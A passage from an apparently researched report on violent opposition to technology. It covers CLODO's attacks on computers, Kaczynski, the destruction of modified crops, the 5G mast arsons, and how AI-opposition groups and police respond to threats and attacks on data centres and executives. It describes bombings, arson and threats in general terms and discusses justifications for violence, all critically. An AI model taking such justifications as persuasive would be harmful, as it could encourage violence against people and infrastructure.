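Critics call the American response the "Green Scare", after the anti-communist Red Scares. The Intercept (2019) reports that the fur and biomedical industries had lobbied for years for action against activists who cost them millions of dollars, and seized their opportunity after the attacks of September 2001. So-called eco-terrorism then became the Justice Department's leading domestic terrorism concern, although an anti-government extremist had killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995. *Operation Backfire* (MacClellan, 2023) reports that some lawmakers worried this focus was distracting the authorities from more severe threats. Carson agreed in her dissertation that animal and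 earth liberation groups could not be the main domestic threat, and urged the FBI to reconsider the time and money it spent on them.

The law review author Kevin Grubbs defends calling activists terrorists when they go too far, however admirable their goals. A fire can kill a firefighter or a caretaker whatever the arsonist intended, and SHAC's threats were meant to frighten people. But a judge can punish arson severely without calling it terrorism. The label also depends heavily on judgement, as Carson's shift from 59 to 17 per cent shows.

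The case of Eric McDavid shows how informants and terrorism enhancements can together produce an injustice. The FBI paid a young woman to infiltrate his circle, where she encouraged a plan to bomb targets in California and supplied money and a place to stay. McDavid, who was attracted to her, never carried out an attack. He was sentenced to almost 20 years in prison and served nine before a court released him in 2015, because the government had withheld documents that could have helped his defence. In Britain, an undercover police officer who infiltrated the ALF in the 1980s fathered a child with an activist who did not know he was a police officer.

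Critics also feared that the laws would frighten people out of lawful protest. The 2006 Act says that it does not prohibit peaceful picketing or other protected speech, and prosecutors have seldom used it. In 2014 a federal appeals court dismissed a challenge by five activists because they had not shown that they were likely to be prosecuted. But people can fear a law without good legal reasons. Carson and colleagues had trouble finding their first interviewee because many activists worried that describing even legal campaigning could get them into trouble. Frightened campaigners may also be less willing to warn the police about a violent colleague.

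## What ended the campaigns against computers, modified crops and phone masts?

These campaigns ended in different ways. Police caught Theodore Kaczynski and the anarchists who shot an Italian nuclear executive, but a French group that attacked computer companies stopped without anyone learning who its members were. Activists who destroyed genetically modified crops in Britain and France eventually had few left to target, partly because governments and companies had given in. Fires at British phone masts became rare within months, for several reasons, and nobody has been able to tell how much each contributed.

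| Campaign | Dates | Scale | Main response | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLODO, France | 1980–1983 | Ten attacks or attempts; nobody hurt | Police investigation | Stopped, members unidentified |
| Kaczynski, United States | 1978–1995 | 16 bombs; three dead, 23 injured | FBI investigation; publication of his manifesto | Arrest in 1996 |
| Anarchist cell, Italy | 2012 | One executive wounded | Arrests and prison | Cell ended; its network continued |
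| Eco-extremist network, Mexico and Chile | From 2011 | 48 claimed attacks | Few known arrests | Faded for unclear reasons |
| Crop destruction, Europe | Late 1990s to early 2010s | About 80 attacks on public research alone | Trials, fences, dialogue, bans on cultivation | Few crops left to attack |
| Phone-mast fires, Britain | Spring 2020 | 77 fires by early May | Arrests; removal of online posts | Faded within months |

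### Computer companies around Toulouse

The Committee for the Liquidation or Subversion of Computers, known by its French initials CLODO (also slang for a homeless person), announced itself in April 1980 after a fire at the Toulouse offices of Philips Data Systems. Suspicion first fell on Action directe, a far-left armed group. CLODO proved it was responsible by listing the contents of the director's desk, according to Computer Weekly's *AI interview* with the researcher and film-maker Thomas Dekeyser. In its statement, the group called the computer "the preferred tool of the dominant" and said its members worked in computing.

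*Résister aux sociétés de contrôle, subvertir l'informatique dominante* (Tréguer, 2019) puts the damage from that fire at nearly two million francs. CLODO attacked several more companies that year, then did nothing for two years. Its most destructive attack came in January 1983, when an explosion did 30 million francs of damage to the local prefecture's computer centre. Its last known attack was a fire at another computer company that December.

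Police suspected that the bombers knew the prefecture building. They raided a Toulouse radio station the same month and arrested five people, but could not connect any of them with CLODO. In May 1984, after CLODO had stopped its attacks, a French Senate report named it and Action directe as the best-known examples of "ideological terrorism" in France.

Nobody knows why CLODO stopped. The investigation may have frightened its members, although they carried on for 11 months after the raid. Dekeyser argues that attacks on computers win less sympathy now because everyone depends on computers. In 1980 computers belonged mostly to companies, armies and police forces, whereas someone who cuts a cable today may be "ruining thousands of ordinary people's days". This change came too late to explain why CLODO stopped, since few French homes had a computer in 1983. Even then the group had critics on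 the left, including the French Communist Party, which accused it of fighting the tools of labour.

CLODO's members probably avoided prison through secrecy. As far as anyone knows, none of them ever boasted or informed on the others, as a member of the Family later did in the United States. But the group did not noticeably slow the spread of computers, and others still shared its grievance long after it was gone. Lubrano describes a 2022 anarchist attack in Grenoble that cut off power to thousands of people to hit two microelectronics companies.

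A similar burst of attacks hit American universities a decade before CLODO. Larson (2023) describes a "brief yet intense rash" of sabotage at campus computer centres in the late 1960s, when many students associated the machines with the Vietnam War. The attacks subsided as American troops came home. Most of the attackers probably cared more about the war than about the computers.

### The capture of Kaczynski

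Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor who lived alone in a cabin in Montana, sent or planted bombs for 17 years. More than 150 people worked full time on the FBI investigation at its height, but they did not find him. After a witness saw him in Salt Lake City in 1987, he set off no bombs for six years. He may have paused because he feared being recognized, though he also spent the time trying to build deadlier bombs.

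In 1995 Kaczynski offered to stop killing if a major newspaper printed his manifesto. The Attorney General and the director of the FBI recommended publication, partly because they hoped a reader would recognise the author. Linda Patrik, the wife of Kaczynski's brother David, already suspected him. When David read the manifesto, he recognised ideas and turns of phrase from his brother's letters. The couple gave the FBI some of Kaczynski's old writings through a lawyer, and agents arrested Kaczynski in April 1996. He pleaded guilty in 1998 and died in prison in 2023.

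Giving in to Kaczynski's threat and publishing his manifesto helped to catch him, but the same approach would probably have failed against CLODO. Kaczynski had written 35,000 words in a distinctive style, and his brother knew that style and was willing to act. CLODO published short statements that may have had several authors. Publishing the manifesto helped the investigation, but it also gave a murderer a readership that he still has.

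Kaczynski's arrest ended his campaign because he had no accomplices. The arrest depended on the cooperation of his brother David. The government sought the death penalty against David's wishes before it accepted a guilty plea. In future cases, people may be slower to report a brother if they expect the state to execute him.

### Anarchists and eco-extremists in Italy and Mexico

Arrests achieve less against a network that anyone can join. In May 2012 two members of the Informal Anarchist Federation shot Roberto Adinolfi, the head of Ansaldo Nucleare, in the leg in Genoa. Police arrested Alfredo Cospito and Nicola Gai four months later, and a court sentenced each to between nine and 11 years in prison. This ended their cell, but other anarchists kept using the federation's name.

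In 2022 the Italian authorities moved Cospito to the strict isolation regime they use for Mafia bosses, and he went on hunger strike. Anarchists in several countries responded by attacking Italian targets in his support, including a diplomat's car in Athens. The attackers were presumably committed anarchists already, so his treatment may have prompted attacks without creating new extremists.

The Mexican network, Individualists Tending Towards the Wild, injured two academics with a parcel bomb at a technology institute near Mexico City in August 2011. It also claimed the killing of a scientist that year. In 2017 a parcel bomb reached the home of Óscar Landerretche, head of the Chilean mining company Codelco. Lubrano attributes the attack to the network. The network also claimed the murder of a student at Mexico's national university that year, but a court later convicted her boyfriend, so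 its 48 claimed attacks may include other people's crimes.

Lubrano gives no reason for the network's decline. Chilean police arrested a man in 2019 over the Codelco bomb, but no Mexican operation like the FBI's against the Family is known. Isolation may have contributed. The network had come to welcome the deaths of bystanders, many anarchists publicly condemned it, and few people would join or shelter a group whose attacks might kill them.

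### Crop destruction in Britain and France

Some opponents of genetically modified crops raided fields at night, but others did so in daylight, invited journalists and waited for the police. The open raids were closer to civil disobedience than CLODO's attacks were, although both destroyed property.

In July 1999 Lord Melchett, the head of Greenpeace in Britain, and 27 others cut down part of a field of modified maize in Norfolk. They argued that they had a lawful excuse because pollen from the maize could have contaminated neighbouring crops. A jury acquitted them of theft but could not agree on criminal damage, and in September 2000 a second jury acquitted them of that charge as well.

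French activists founded the Faucheurs volontaires (Voluntary Reapers) in 2003. Members publicly pledged to destroy modified crops and accept the legal consequences. A court in Orléans acquitted 49 of them on grounds of necessity in 2005, but an appeals court reversed the verdict in 2006. José Bové, a sheep farmer who had led some of the raids, went to prison and later won a seat in the European Parliament.

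In 2012 the French plant scientist Marcel Kuntz counted about 80 attacks on trials of modified crops run by universities and government institutes in Europe, mainly in France, Germany, Britain and Switzerland. Kuntz is an outspoken supporter of modified crops, but his count leaves out companies' trials and farmers' commercial fields, so the total must have been higher.

The raids seldom injured anyone, but they could be very hard on farmers. *The history of GM crops in Italy* reports that a farmer in south-west France who grew modified maize for his pigs killed himself in 2007, with a leaflet beside him announcing a demonstration in his field that day. The leaflet does not prove that the protest caused his death, but anyone who calls crop destruction harmless should consider his death.

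### Dialogue, fences and the law

Researchers at Colmar, in eastern France, tried to prevent sabotage by planning a trial of modified grapevines with a local committee that included opponents of the technology. In August 2010, 65 activists uprooted the vines anyway. *"Interactive Technology Assessment" and Beyond*, an account from the project's side, concludes that no field trial can have absolute physical protection and that a small part of the public will always refuse this kind of dialogue. It still defends the committee, because the arguments there improved the research.

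Tougher penalties did not stop them either. In 2008 the French parliament made destroying an authorised modified crop a specific offence, punishable by up to three years in prison if the crop was part of a research trial. The Colmar raid came two years later. Longer sentences are less likely to deter people who have publicly pledged to go to prison.

Scientists at Rothamsted, a research institute north of London, had more success in 2012. They were growing wheat genetically modified to give off a smell that aphids use as an alarm signal. A group called Take the Flour Back announced that it would destroy the crop on 27 May. The scientists replied with an open letter and a video asking the protesters to talk to them first, and thousands of people signed a petition in their support. A lone intruder did minor damage a week before the protest. On the day, about 200 people came, and police kept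 them away from the wheat.

The appeal won the scientists sympathy and may have reduced the turnout, but the police and a new fence physically protected the crop. Fencing and other security cost about £2.2 million, three times as much as the £732,000 research. The completed trial showed that the wheat did not repel aphids in the field, a result that opponents could use and would not have had if they had destroyed the crop.

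Swiss researchers faced a smaller version of the same problem. Thomas Bernauer and colleagues calculated in 2011 that Swiss field trials had spent 78 cents on security for every euro spent on research. Saboteurs can therefore make research much more expensive even when they fail to destroy it. *The history of GM crops in Italy* reports that fear of protests was enough to block field trials in the Netherlands, although the Dutch government favoured the technology.

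### Did the crop saboteurs win?

The campaigners against modified crops got much of what they wanted. French farmers planted no modified maize after 2007, and a law of 2 June 2014 banned its cultivation. The law covered only maize, but no other modified crop was grown commercially in Europe. British farmers never grew modified crops commercially. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States, citing a lack of acceptance in Europe.

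It is much less clear that sabotage produced these results. During the Voluntary Reapers' most active years, French farmers increased their planting of modified maize from 493 hectares in 2005 to 21,200 in 2007, so the raids evidently did not deter most of them. Planting fell only in 2008, when the government suspended cultivation after national talks on environmental policy.

Lawful pressure had also begun earlier and reached much further. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* attributes Europe's strict rules to consumers' scepticism and effective lobbying by environmental groups, after food scares such as "mad cow disease" had damaged public trust. European governments had stopped approving new modified crops by 1999, four years before the Voluntary Reapers formed. British supermarkets, under pressure from shoppers who avoided modified food, were already removing modified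 ingredients from their own products.

The raids may still have helped by keeping the subject in the news and making research more expensive. Their effect is hard to measure separately because they took place where the public was already hostile. That hostility encouraged juries to acquit and politicians to restrict the crops, and might have led to the same restrictions without sabotage. Spanish farmers grew modified maize on a large scale under the same European rules, so national politics mattered.

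The victory was also incomplete. The EU has authorised more than 60 types of modified plant for import as food or animal feed. Mark Lynas, a British campaigner who destroyed field trials before changing his mind, says regulation has made the technology "prohibitively expensive to all but the very biggest corporations". *Genetic Modification for Agriculture*, which quotes him, is a one-sided defence of the technology, but his point deserves attention from anyone who opposes corporate control of food. Public institutes such as Rothamsted mostly could not move their research to another continent, as large companies could.

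Crop destruction probably declined because there were few modified crops left to destroy. Recent events in Italy support this. Italian authorities began to allow field trials of gene-edited plants again after two decades of a de facto ban, and in June 2024 vandals destroyed the first one, a plot of rice near Pavia. Some people were still willing to attack trials after 20 years, despite prosecutions elsewhere.

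Crop saboteurs could also benefit from a local success in a way that someone who fears extinction from AI could not. A French farmer who wanted no modified pollen on his land gained from a French ban even if Spain planted more modified crops.

### Fires at phone masts

Britain's phone-mast fires began in early April 2020, during the first coronavirus lockdown. A false theory had spread online that 5G, the new generation of mobile network, caused Covid-19 or helped it spread, and the attackers believed they were preventing deaths. By early May, Mobile UK, the network operators' trade body, had counted 77 arson attacks, including about 20 over the Easter weekend. Many of the masts did not carry 5G, and the attack on one that served a temporary hospital in Birmingham made it harder for Covid patients to call their families.

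Within days, YouTube began to remove videos that linked 5G to the virus, Facebook took down groups that encouraged attacks, and WhatsApp limited the forwarding of popular messages. The removals did not end the attacks immediately, since the Easter fires came after YouTube's announcement. They may have slowed the theory's spread, but the companies were acting on several kinds of false claim about the virus at once, and the theory had already reached a very large audience.

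Police were making arrests by mid-April. In June a judge jailed a man for three years for burning a mast at Kirkby, near Liverpool. The fires had become less frequent by then, so his sentence cannot explain the decline, though the earlier arrests might. The government also began to ease the lockdown in May, which gave people more to do and perhaps less reason to look for someone to blame. The operators repaired the masts and kept building the 5G network.

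For *Pylons Ablaze* (2020), the psychologists Daniel Jolley and Jenny Paterson surveyed 601 people in Britain to study why some approved of the fires. Those who believed more strongly in a link between 5G and Covid-19 tended to be angrier, and angrier people were more likely to think violence was justified and to say they might take part in something similar. These links were strongest among the most paranoid respondents. A single survey cannot show whether the belief or the anger came first, since an angry and suspicious person may adopt a theory because it gives them something to blame.

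If the belief did help to cause the fires, refuting it was a sensible way to reduce them. It was easy to refute, because the virus was spreading in countries without 5G. Fear of extinction from AI is harder for the authorities to counter. It has lasted for years, eminent computer scientists share it, and no simple fact could show that it is mistaken. Platforms can still remove calls to burn buildings, but removing posts that express the fear itself would mean censoring a serious scientific dispute.

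## Can moderates restrain their own radicals?

Moderates can sometimes restrain radicals who want their approval, but they have little influence over people who have left the movement or never joined it. Most British animal-rights activists opposed hurting people, and the movement never killed anyone, but a few members still carried out bombing campaigns. Groups opposed to frontier AI have written rules against violence, policed their forums, expelled members and reported one of their own founders to the police. Nobody has measured how many attacks, if any, these efforts have prevented.

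### Five kinds of internal brake

Most violent groups do less harm than they could. The police and the public explain part of this, but members also hold one another back. *The internal brakes on violent escalation* (Busher, Holbrook and Macklin, 2018) sorts these "internal brakes" into five types, based on studies of jihadists in Britain and abroad, the British extreme right of the 1990s and British animal liberation activists. The third column of the table gives an example of each type from this research, and the last gives the closest match in the movement against AI.

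| Type of brake | How it works | Example from another movement | Closest match among AI's opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Members argue that violence will fail or backfire | Veterans of Algeria's civil war warned other jihadists that excessive violence loses public support | Yudkowsky argues that attacking one company cannot stop AI |
| Moral | Members call certain acts or targets wrong | Al-Qaeda's leader issued guidelines in 2013 on whom fighters must not attack | PauseAI says everyone deserves to be safe, including Altman |
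| Self-image | Violence clashes with members' idea of who they are | Islamic State's execution videos made some British sympathisers question whether its cause was just | Stop AI's members describe their group as nonviolent |
| Limits on who counts as an enemy | Members see opponents as individuals or possible allies | Some far-right activists regretted attacking left-wing newspaper sellers, whom they distinguished from militants | Stop AI's members prayed for AI company employees |
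| Organisational | The group's plans and structure leave less room for violence | The British National Party (BNP), a far-right party, concentrated on winning elections | PauseAI US lobbies Congress |

A group can have tactical reasons not to kill without having a moral objection to killing. Ronnie Lee, who helped found the Animal Liberation Front (ALF), once said that its reasons for killing nobody were tactical, not moral. That kind of restraint fails as soon as someone decides that killing would work.

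Busher and colleagues describe the brakes but don't measure how well they work. They also warn against using them as a checklist for judging how dangerous a group is. A sudden increase in arguments against violence could mean that members firmly oppose it, or that some of them have begun to advocate it.

Moderates can act as an internal brake on radicals only to the extent that the radicals see them as part of the same movement. PauseAI might therefore have some influence over a stranger who fears extinction, but the anarchists who burned the building site at Meudon have no reason to care what PauseAI thinks of arson.

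### How British animal activists held back

*The Internal Brakes on Violent Escalation* (Busher, Holbrook and Macklin, 2019), a longer report on the same project, offers two readings of the British animal liberation movement. The British security and intelligence agencies partly fund the centre that commissioned the report. On the more hopeful reading, the brakes worked remarkably well for 40 years, even as new laws restricted protest and several activists died in confrontations with their opponents.

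After Mike Hill, a young hunt saboteur, died in 1991, a vigil outside the home of the driver involved turned into a raid on the house. When Tom Worby, another young saboteur, died two years later, many activists wanted revenge. The local saboteurs asked them to stay calm because any retaliation would fall on the locals, and the others respected their wishes. Some saboteurs reached an understanding with hunters they knew. One activist recalled a hunter who told him the dates of meets, and others who bought him drinks afterwards.

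Activists also punished a colleague's recklessness at least once. In 1995 arsonists attacked a pub used by two exporters of live animals while the landlord's family was upstairs. The ALF's supporters' group usually gave money to activists facing trial, but its members narrowly voted against doing so in this case. They still offered moral support. No similar attack followed, perhaps because the vote or the arrests discouraged imitators.

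The other reading is that the brakes failed repeatedly. In the winter of 1985–86, activists attacked scientists' homes with small bombs and planted four car bombs. A group calling itself the Justice Department claimed 31 attacks in 1993 and about 100 the following year, many of them with bombs sent by post. One slightly injured a secretary at a shipping company when it exploded in her hands. Busher and colleagues acknowledge that in some cases luck, more than careful planning, prevented deaths.

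Radicals could avoid the ALF's rule against harming people by using another name. Lee suggested this in 1981, when he said that the ALF should keep its policy but that nothing prevented others from founding groups that allowed violence. Isolation further weakened the restraints on radicals. Two of the 1990s bombers worked largely alone, and members of one small cell said they no longer took part in local animal-rights groups. Fear of prison also deterred activists less when they knew the movement would help pay their costs.

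### Rules and moderators in AI groups

PauseAI's rules are stricter than Stop AI's because they forbid all law-breaking. PauseAI also counts damage to property as violence, although its written code does not say so. Goldman reports that PauseAI vets volunteers and tightly controls its message. Stop AI allows blockades but not violence. It took ideas from *The Methods of Nonviolent Action*, a 1973 book by the political scientist Gene Sharp that describes sit-ins, "nonviolent obstruction" and deliberately seeking imprisonment. Such tactics give angry members a drastic way to act without hurting anyone.

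Written rules do little to restrain someone who rarely posts. Daniel Moreno-Gama, who has pleaded not guilty to attacking Altman's home, posted on PauseAI's forum only about once every three weeks, and moderators warned him over a single ambiguous message. He posted even less with Stop AI, because he stopped after the group told him firmly that talk of violence would get him banned. Both groups enforced their rules, but if the charges are true, neither response stopped him.

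PauseAI banned him after the attack. According to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), a moderator began deleting his messages, as PauseAI normally does after a ban, but stopped after realising that investigators might need them. Discord, which hosts the forum, also banned him for "off-platform behavior", Fortune reported. The bans distanced PauseAI and Discord from him, but he was already in custody.

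The animal liberation movement debated violence in a magazine called *Arkangel*. Some of the movement's more radical members set it up to unite the movement, and moderates repeatedly used it to condemn violent tactics. Forums that ban all talk of violence give moderates no such opportunity. They have good reasons for the ban, since an open debate could teach frightened readers the lesser-evil argument, and hostile journalists could quote the worst posts. A forum could instead ban only public advocacy of violence and ask an experienced member to speak privately to anyone who raises the subject. Nobody knows whether such a conversation would have made any difference to Moreno-Gama.

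### Expelling a member and warning the police

Expulsion shows other members where the limits are, but it can also remove a radical from the people who might have restrained him. The BNP formed Combat 18 to protect itself from anti-fascists, then banned the group while trying to become a respectable party. Busher, Holbrook and Macklin (2021), in *How the “Internal Brakes” on Violent Escalation Work and Fail*, report that Combat 18 became more violent as the party's moderates lost influence over it. The evidence from the animal-rights movement is less clear. In May 1984 an established anti-vivisection society evicted the ALF's supporters' group from its London offices, and the bombs at scientists' homes came less than two years later. But activists had already sent letter bombs in 1982, so the eviction may have changed little.

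After PauseAI expelled Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter in 2024, they still belonged to a group that banned violence, Stop AI, which they had founded. When Stop AI expelled Kirchner over an alleged assault in November 2025, he had no similar group to join. A fellow activist, who had protested against nuclear proliferation as a young woman, had sometimes urged him to calm down because Stop AI would need mass support. By his colleagues' account, this strategic argument failed to restrain him. Stop AI could hardly have kept a man accused of beating one of its members, but his friends could stay in touch with him, and they searched for him after he disappeared.

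Stop AI's members say they first called the San Francisco police the day after the alleged assault, and that nothing came of the call. They dealt with the matter privately for a few days. After he missed his court date, they went to his flat in West Oakland and found it unlocked, with his laptop and phone still there. They called the police again and warned several AI companies that he was missing and might be dangerous. Another AI safety advocate phoned companies' security teams. OpenAI locked down its offices five days after the alleged assault.

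We can't know whether these warnings prevented an attack, because nobody knows whether Kirchner was planning one. They gave the companies time to protect their staff. They also show that members of Stop AI were willing to call a police force that had arrested several of them. Busher and colleagues count reluctance to see the police as the enemy among the internal brakes. An anarchist cell would be much less likely to make such a call. But the warnings came only after an alleged assault, and an adviser to Stop AI later wrote that he felt responsible for not realising how far Kirchner might go.

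Groups might act earlier by making it easier for someone to back down. Busher and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to turn away from violence if they can do so without losing face. In the last years of the campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences, when many activists were afraid of prison, some argued that the movement needed milder tactics to win public support. This allowed them to retreat without admitting they were frightened. The researchers have only limited evidence of this process because few activists want to discuss it.

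### Is condemnation empty?

AI groups condemned the April 2026 attack on Altman's home quickly and without qualification. On the day it happened, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026) called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" and urged the authorities to punish whoever was responsible. PauseAI condemned "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment" and wished Altman and his family safety and peace. Four days after the attack, Stop AI said its leaders were committed to nonviolence "in both actions and statements". PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* also calls such attacks "morally wrong", an objection that would apply even if the attacks worked.

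All of these groups had a selfish reason to condemn the attack, since the public might otherwise have blamed them for it. Busher and colleagues admit this makes the groups' sincerity hard to judge, but they think criticism straight after an attack can influence what happens next. Animal-rights activists filled their magazines with condemnation after bombings in Bristol in 1989 and 1990, and nobody in the movement used that type of explosive device again. However, the wave of letter bombs began only three years later. The Islamic State's murder of Alan Henning, an aid worker, upset British jihadists in an online group. They began to concentrate on police officers and soldiers as targets, but some still planned an attack. In both cases, condemnation may have changed the kind of violence without ending it.

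Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has long argued that apocalyptic messages radicalise people, thinks condemning violence is not enough if the warnings of doom continue. She told Goldman the real question was how long the people "fueling AI panic" expected to avoid responsibility. She accepts that Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has never advocated violence. Mauro Lubrano replied that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups, and that ignoring people's concerns can itself breed resentment.

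Neither Moreno-Gama's case nor Kirchner's shows what gentler language would have achieved. But condemnation would be much less convincing from someone who also told followers that every lawful method had failed.

Some of the rhetoric has changed, too. Stop AI fell out with a founder over its gentler message, and PauseAI lost an ally when it disowned Elmore's organisation over her language. Because these changes damaged relationships, they are better evidence of sincerity than a press statement, but they don't show that milder language prevents attacks.

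### Do lawful channels prevent lone attacks?

Valerie Sizemore, a co-leader of Stop AI, told Goldman that nonviolent organising mattered even more after the attack, because it gives people "something other than violence to do". PauseAI has made a similar argument.

Research gives this idea some support. Busher and colleagues argue that when a government restricts legal protest, moderates struggle to argue for restraint and radicals can more easily present violence as a last resort. Restraint can also gain support when legal politics looks promising. After the BNP won its first council seat in 1993, its leaders began to replace street marches with electoral campaigning, although Combat 18 did not follow. Robin Webb, a former ALF spokesman, claimed that animal-rights violence eased in the late 1990s because activists hoped that the Labour Party would keep its promises on animal welfare. He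 had an interest in blaming politicians, and arrests could also explain the lull.

These examples concern people who belonged to a movement and heard its arguments. Moreno-Gama seems to have done little campaigning, and Elmore says he never got further into the process of joining. His case is therefore a poor test of whether regular meetings and lobbying with other people would restrain someone who acts alone.

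A better test would follow many people with similar fears and compare those who joined a lawful campaign with those who did not. Even then, joiners might have been calmer or less isolated from the start, and attackers are so rare that the study might not include any. When a friend talks someone out of violence, there is rarely any record of it, so successes are much harder to count than failures.

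Restraint can also come from the attacker himself at the last moment. In 1984 Kerry Noble, a leader of an American extremist group, went to bomb a Kansas City church that welcomed gay people. He hesitated, looked around, saw the people there as no different from himself, and gave up the plan without any moderate group persuading him.

Whoever shot at Ron Gibson's door in Indianapolis may never have heard of PauseAI. If the attacker was a local resident, neighbours who lawfully opposed the same data centre probably had the best chance of restraining him or her.

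## How are governments and AI companies responding, and at what cost?

American police and intelligence agencies have begun to treat hostility to technology as a separate category of extremism, and AI companies are paying analysts to track threats and protests. Local officials and executives face real danger, but some of the warning signs police have chosen would fit millions of lawful critics. Courts in France and Britain have ruled against bans on two groups that used sabotage. Giving residents more say over data centres might reduce the anger, although the evidence for that is weak.

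### A new category of extremist

In May 2026 WIRED reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres, where federal, state and local police share intelligence. Some of the documents use the term "anti-tech violent extremism", which appears in no public FBI or Homeland Security report on domestic extremism, according to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into*. Analysts in New York predicted that upheaval caused by AI over the next five years might fuel large protests that "devolve into civil unrest" and extremist violence.

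The category is very broad. The New York analysts included the case of Ziz LaSota, the alleged leader of the Zizians, while several fusion centres monitored town halls and budget meetings where residents complained about data centres. According to World Journal's *反對數據中心抗議行動升溫 暴力恐嚇與官員死亡威脅頻傳*, officials in Colorado warned police in April that anti-technology ideas were giving anarchists, environmental extremists and white supremacists a common cause. Unlike the monitoring of budget meetings, that warning resembles Mauro Lubrano's research on extremists.

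In a bulletin apparently written on 4 December 2025, analysts at a fusion centre inside the Philadelphia Police Department said they thought extremists were likely to be interested in attacking local data centres, but admitted that they had no specific information about any plan. Their signs of a growing threat included small acts of vandalism, calls for boycotts, "more disruptive First Amendment activity" and extensive criticism of higher electricity bills. The Intercept published the bulletin the following June in *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (2026).

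In some of the more alarming posts they had collected, people wrote about burning data centres down or visiting them with explosives, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could* (2026). The speaker in one meme felt "morally obligated" to sabotage data centres, a joking version of the lesser-evil claim. Commenters beneath it discussed a proposed Amazon site in Pennsylvania as a possible target. The Intercept found other copies of the meme that were unconnected to any particular site.

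The analysts also flagged a blog post calling for a "Butlerian Jihad Against AI". Four months later, prosecutors accused a man who had called himself "Butlerian Jihadist" online of firebombing Sam Altman's home. Many harmless *Dune* fans also use the phrase, so the match doesn't necessarily mean the analysts had spotted a real threat.

The police spokesman, Sergeant Eric Gripp, declined to discuss the bulletin with The Philadelphia Inquirer, which could not independently verify it. He said such assessments are not meant "to characterize lawful activity or constitutionally protected speech as criminal conduct". But listing complaints about bills as a threat indicator encourages officers to treat lawful speech as something close to criminal conduct.

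### Real threats and poor predictions

CNN reviewed more than 100 police reports from the past year and found about 70 cases of alleged threats, intimidation or planned assaults connected with data centres, according to ynet's *האמריקאים יוצאים נגד ה-AI*. More than ten involved bomb threats at building sites. In April, thousands of workers had to leave a site at Eagle Mountain, Utah, after somebody left a threatening note in a portable toilet. Very few of the threats led to violence, but World Journal reports that they took up hundreds of hours of police time.

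Some preparation for attacks involves no surveillance, so civil-liberties lawyers would have little reason to object to it. *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, an opinion article in Police1, argues that officers should learn what a data centre does before they answer an emergency call there. The writer, who worked in policing and national security for decades, wants police and operators to agree in advance who can authorise access and who knows which hospitals or banks depend on the site.

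Predicting who will attack is much harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten million people criticise data centres online and 100 of them will attack something. Suppose police have a warning sign that fits 90 per cent of the future attackers and only 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 90 attackers and about 100,000 harmless people, or roughly 1,100 harmless people for every attacker. Complaining about electricity bills must be a far less accurate sign, since seven in ten Americans do not want a data centre near their home.

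Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the civil-rights organisation NAACP Legal Defense Fund, calls reports of suspicious activity "incredibly unreliable". In Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of 'anti-tech extremists'*, he says such reports let officers "see what they want to see in the facts". Paul Hetznecker, a civil-rights lawyer in Philadelphia, fears that police scrutiny will discourage people from discussing data centres at all.

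The record of fusion centres gives these lawyers reason to worry. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says that the centres have regularly portrayed racial and environmental justice activists as menacing, which probably contributed to heavy-handed policing of their protests. Private companies, including some that activists had protested against, also take part in the centres. In 2010 Pennsylvania's governor apologised because the state had paid a private firm for reports on groups that included opponents of fracking.

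Abrams (2026) proposes in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* that police focus narrowly on signs of violent intent. Under this approach, the Philadelphia analysts could have followed up the posts about explosives and ignored the ones about bills. CSIS researchers see the danger similarly. According to Exame, they worry less about growing opposition to AI than about some opponents coming to see violence as legitimate and necessary.

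Abrams does not always keep to this narrow focus herself. Her examples of the trend include an alleged plot to attack a martial-arts event at the White House with explosive drones. Its link to technology is that one suspect had reportedly been in contact with a group whose many grievances included data centres' water use.

Few of the threats in CNN's review led to violence, so stated intent is a poor predictor too. But police can investigate a death threat without predicting violence, because making one can be a crime in itself. In February 2026, during a dispute over a data centre in Troy, Illinois, a man allegedly wrote on Facebook that people should "just start shooting" those involved. Police arrested him the same day, and he faces charges of intimidation and harassment. He says his words were taken out of context and that the council was not listening to the public.

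### Terrorists and foreign agents

Prosecutors have so far been more cautious than the intelligence analysts in using the term "terrorism". In the Altman case, they raised the possibility of domestic terrorism but have reportedly brought no terrorism charges.

President Trump's administration has been less careful. One of his national security memoranda directs federal agencies to investigate political violence, focusing on groups linked to "anti-Americanism" and "anti-capitalism". In September 2026, Trump claimed in a series of posts that a conspiracy originating in China was behind opposition to AI.

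At about the same time, the Justice Department warned that anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals in public, including at demonstrations, must notify the government or risk prosecution. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"*, infers from the timing that the warning was aimed at AI's opponents, though the department did not name any protests. American law generally treats people as foreign agents only if they act at a foreign principal's request or under its direction, so a resident who merely agrees with Beijing about a data centre should be safe. But few residents will know that, and some may stay away from protests for fear of prosecution.

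An earlier case in Atlanta shows how prosecutors can use an intelligence label in a criminal case. In May 2023 Homeland Security described activists opposed to a police training centre as "alleged" violent extremists motivated partly by "anti-law enforcement sentiment". Georgia's prosecutors cited that claim in a racketeering indictment, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights (2023), a legal advocacy group. About two years later, a judge ruled that the state's attorney general had lacked the authority to bring the charges. The defendants had lived under the accusation in the meantime, and the ruling did not settle whether the label was fair.

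### Protecting infrastructure

After the Berlin blackout, Germany concentrated on finding the arsonists and protecting essential services. In January 2026 the government offered a €1 million reward for information. The same month, the Bundestag passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to assess their risks, prepare for attacks and report disruptions. A 2022 EU directive had required such a law by October 2024, so the blackout probably added urgency to a measure that was already overdue.

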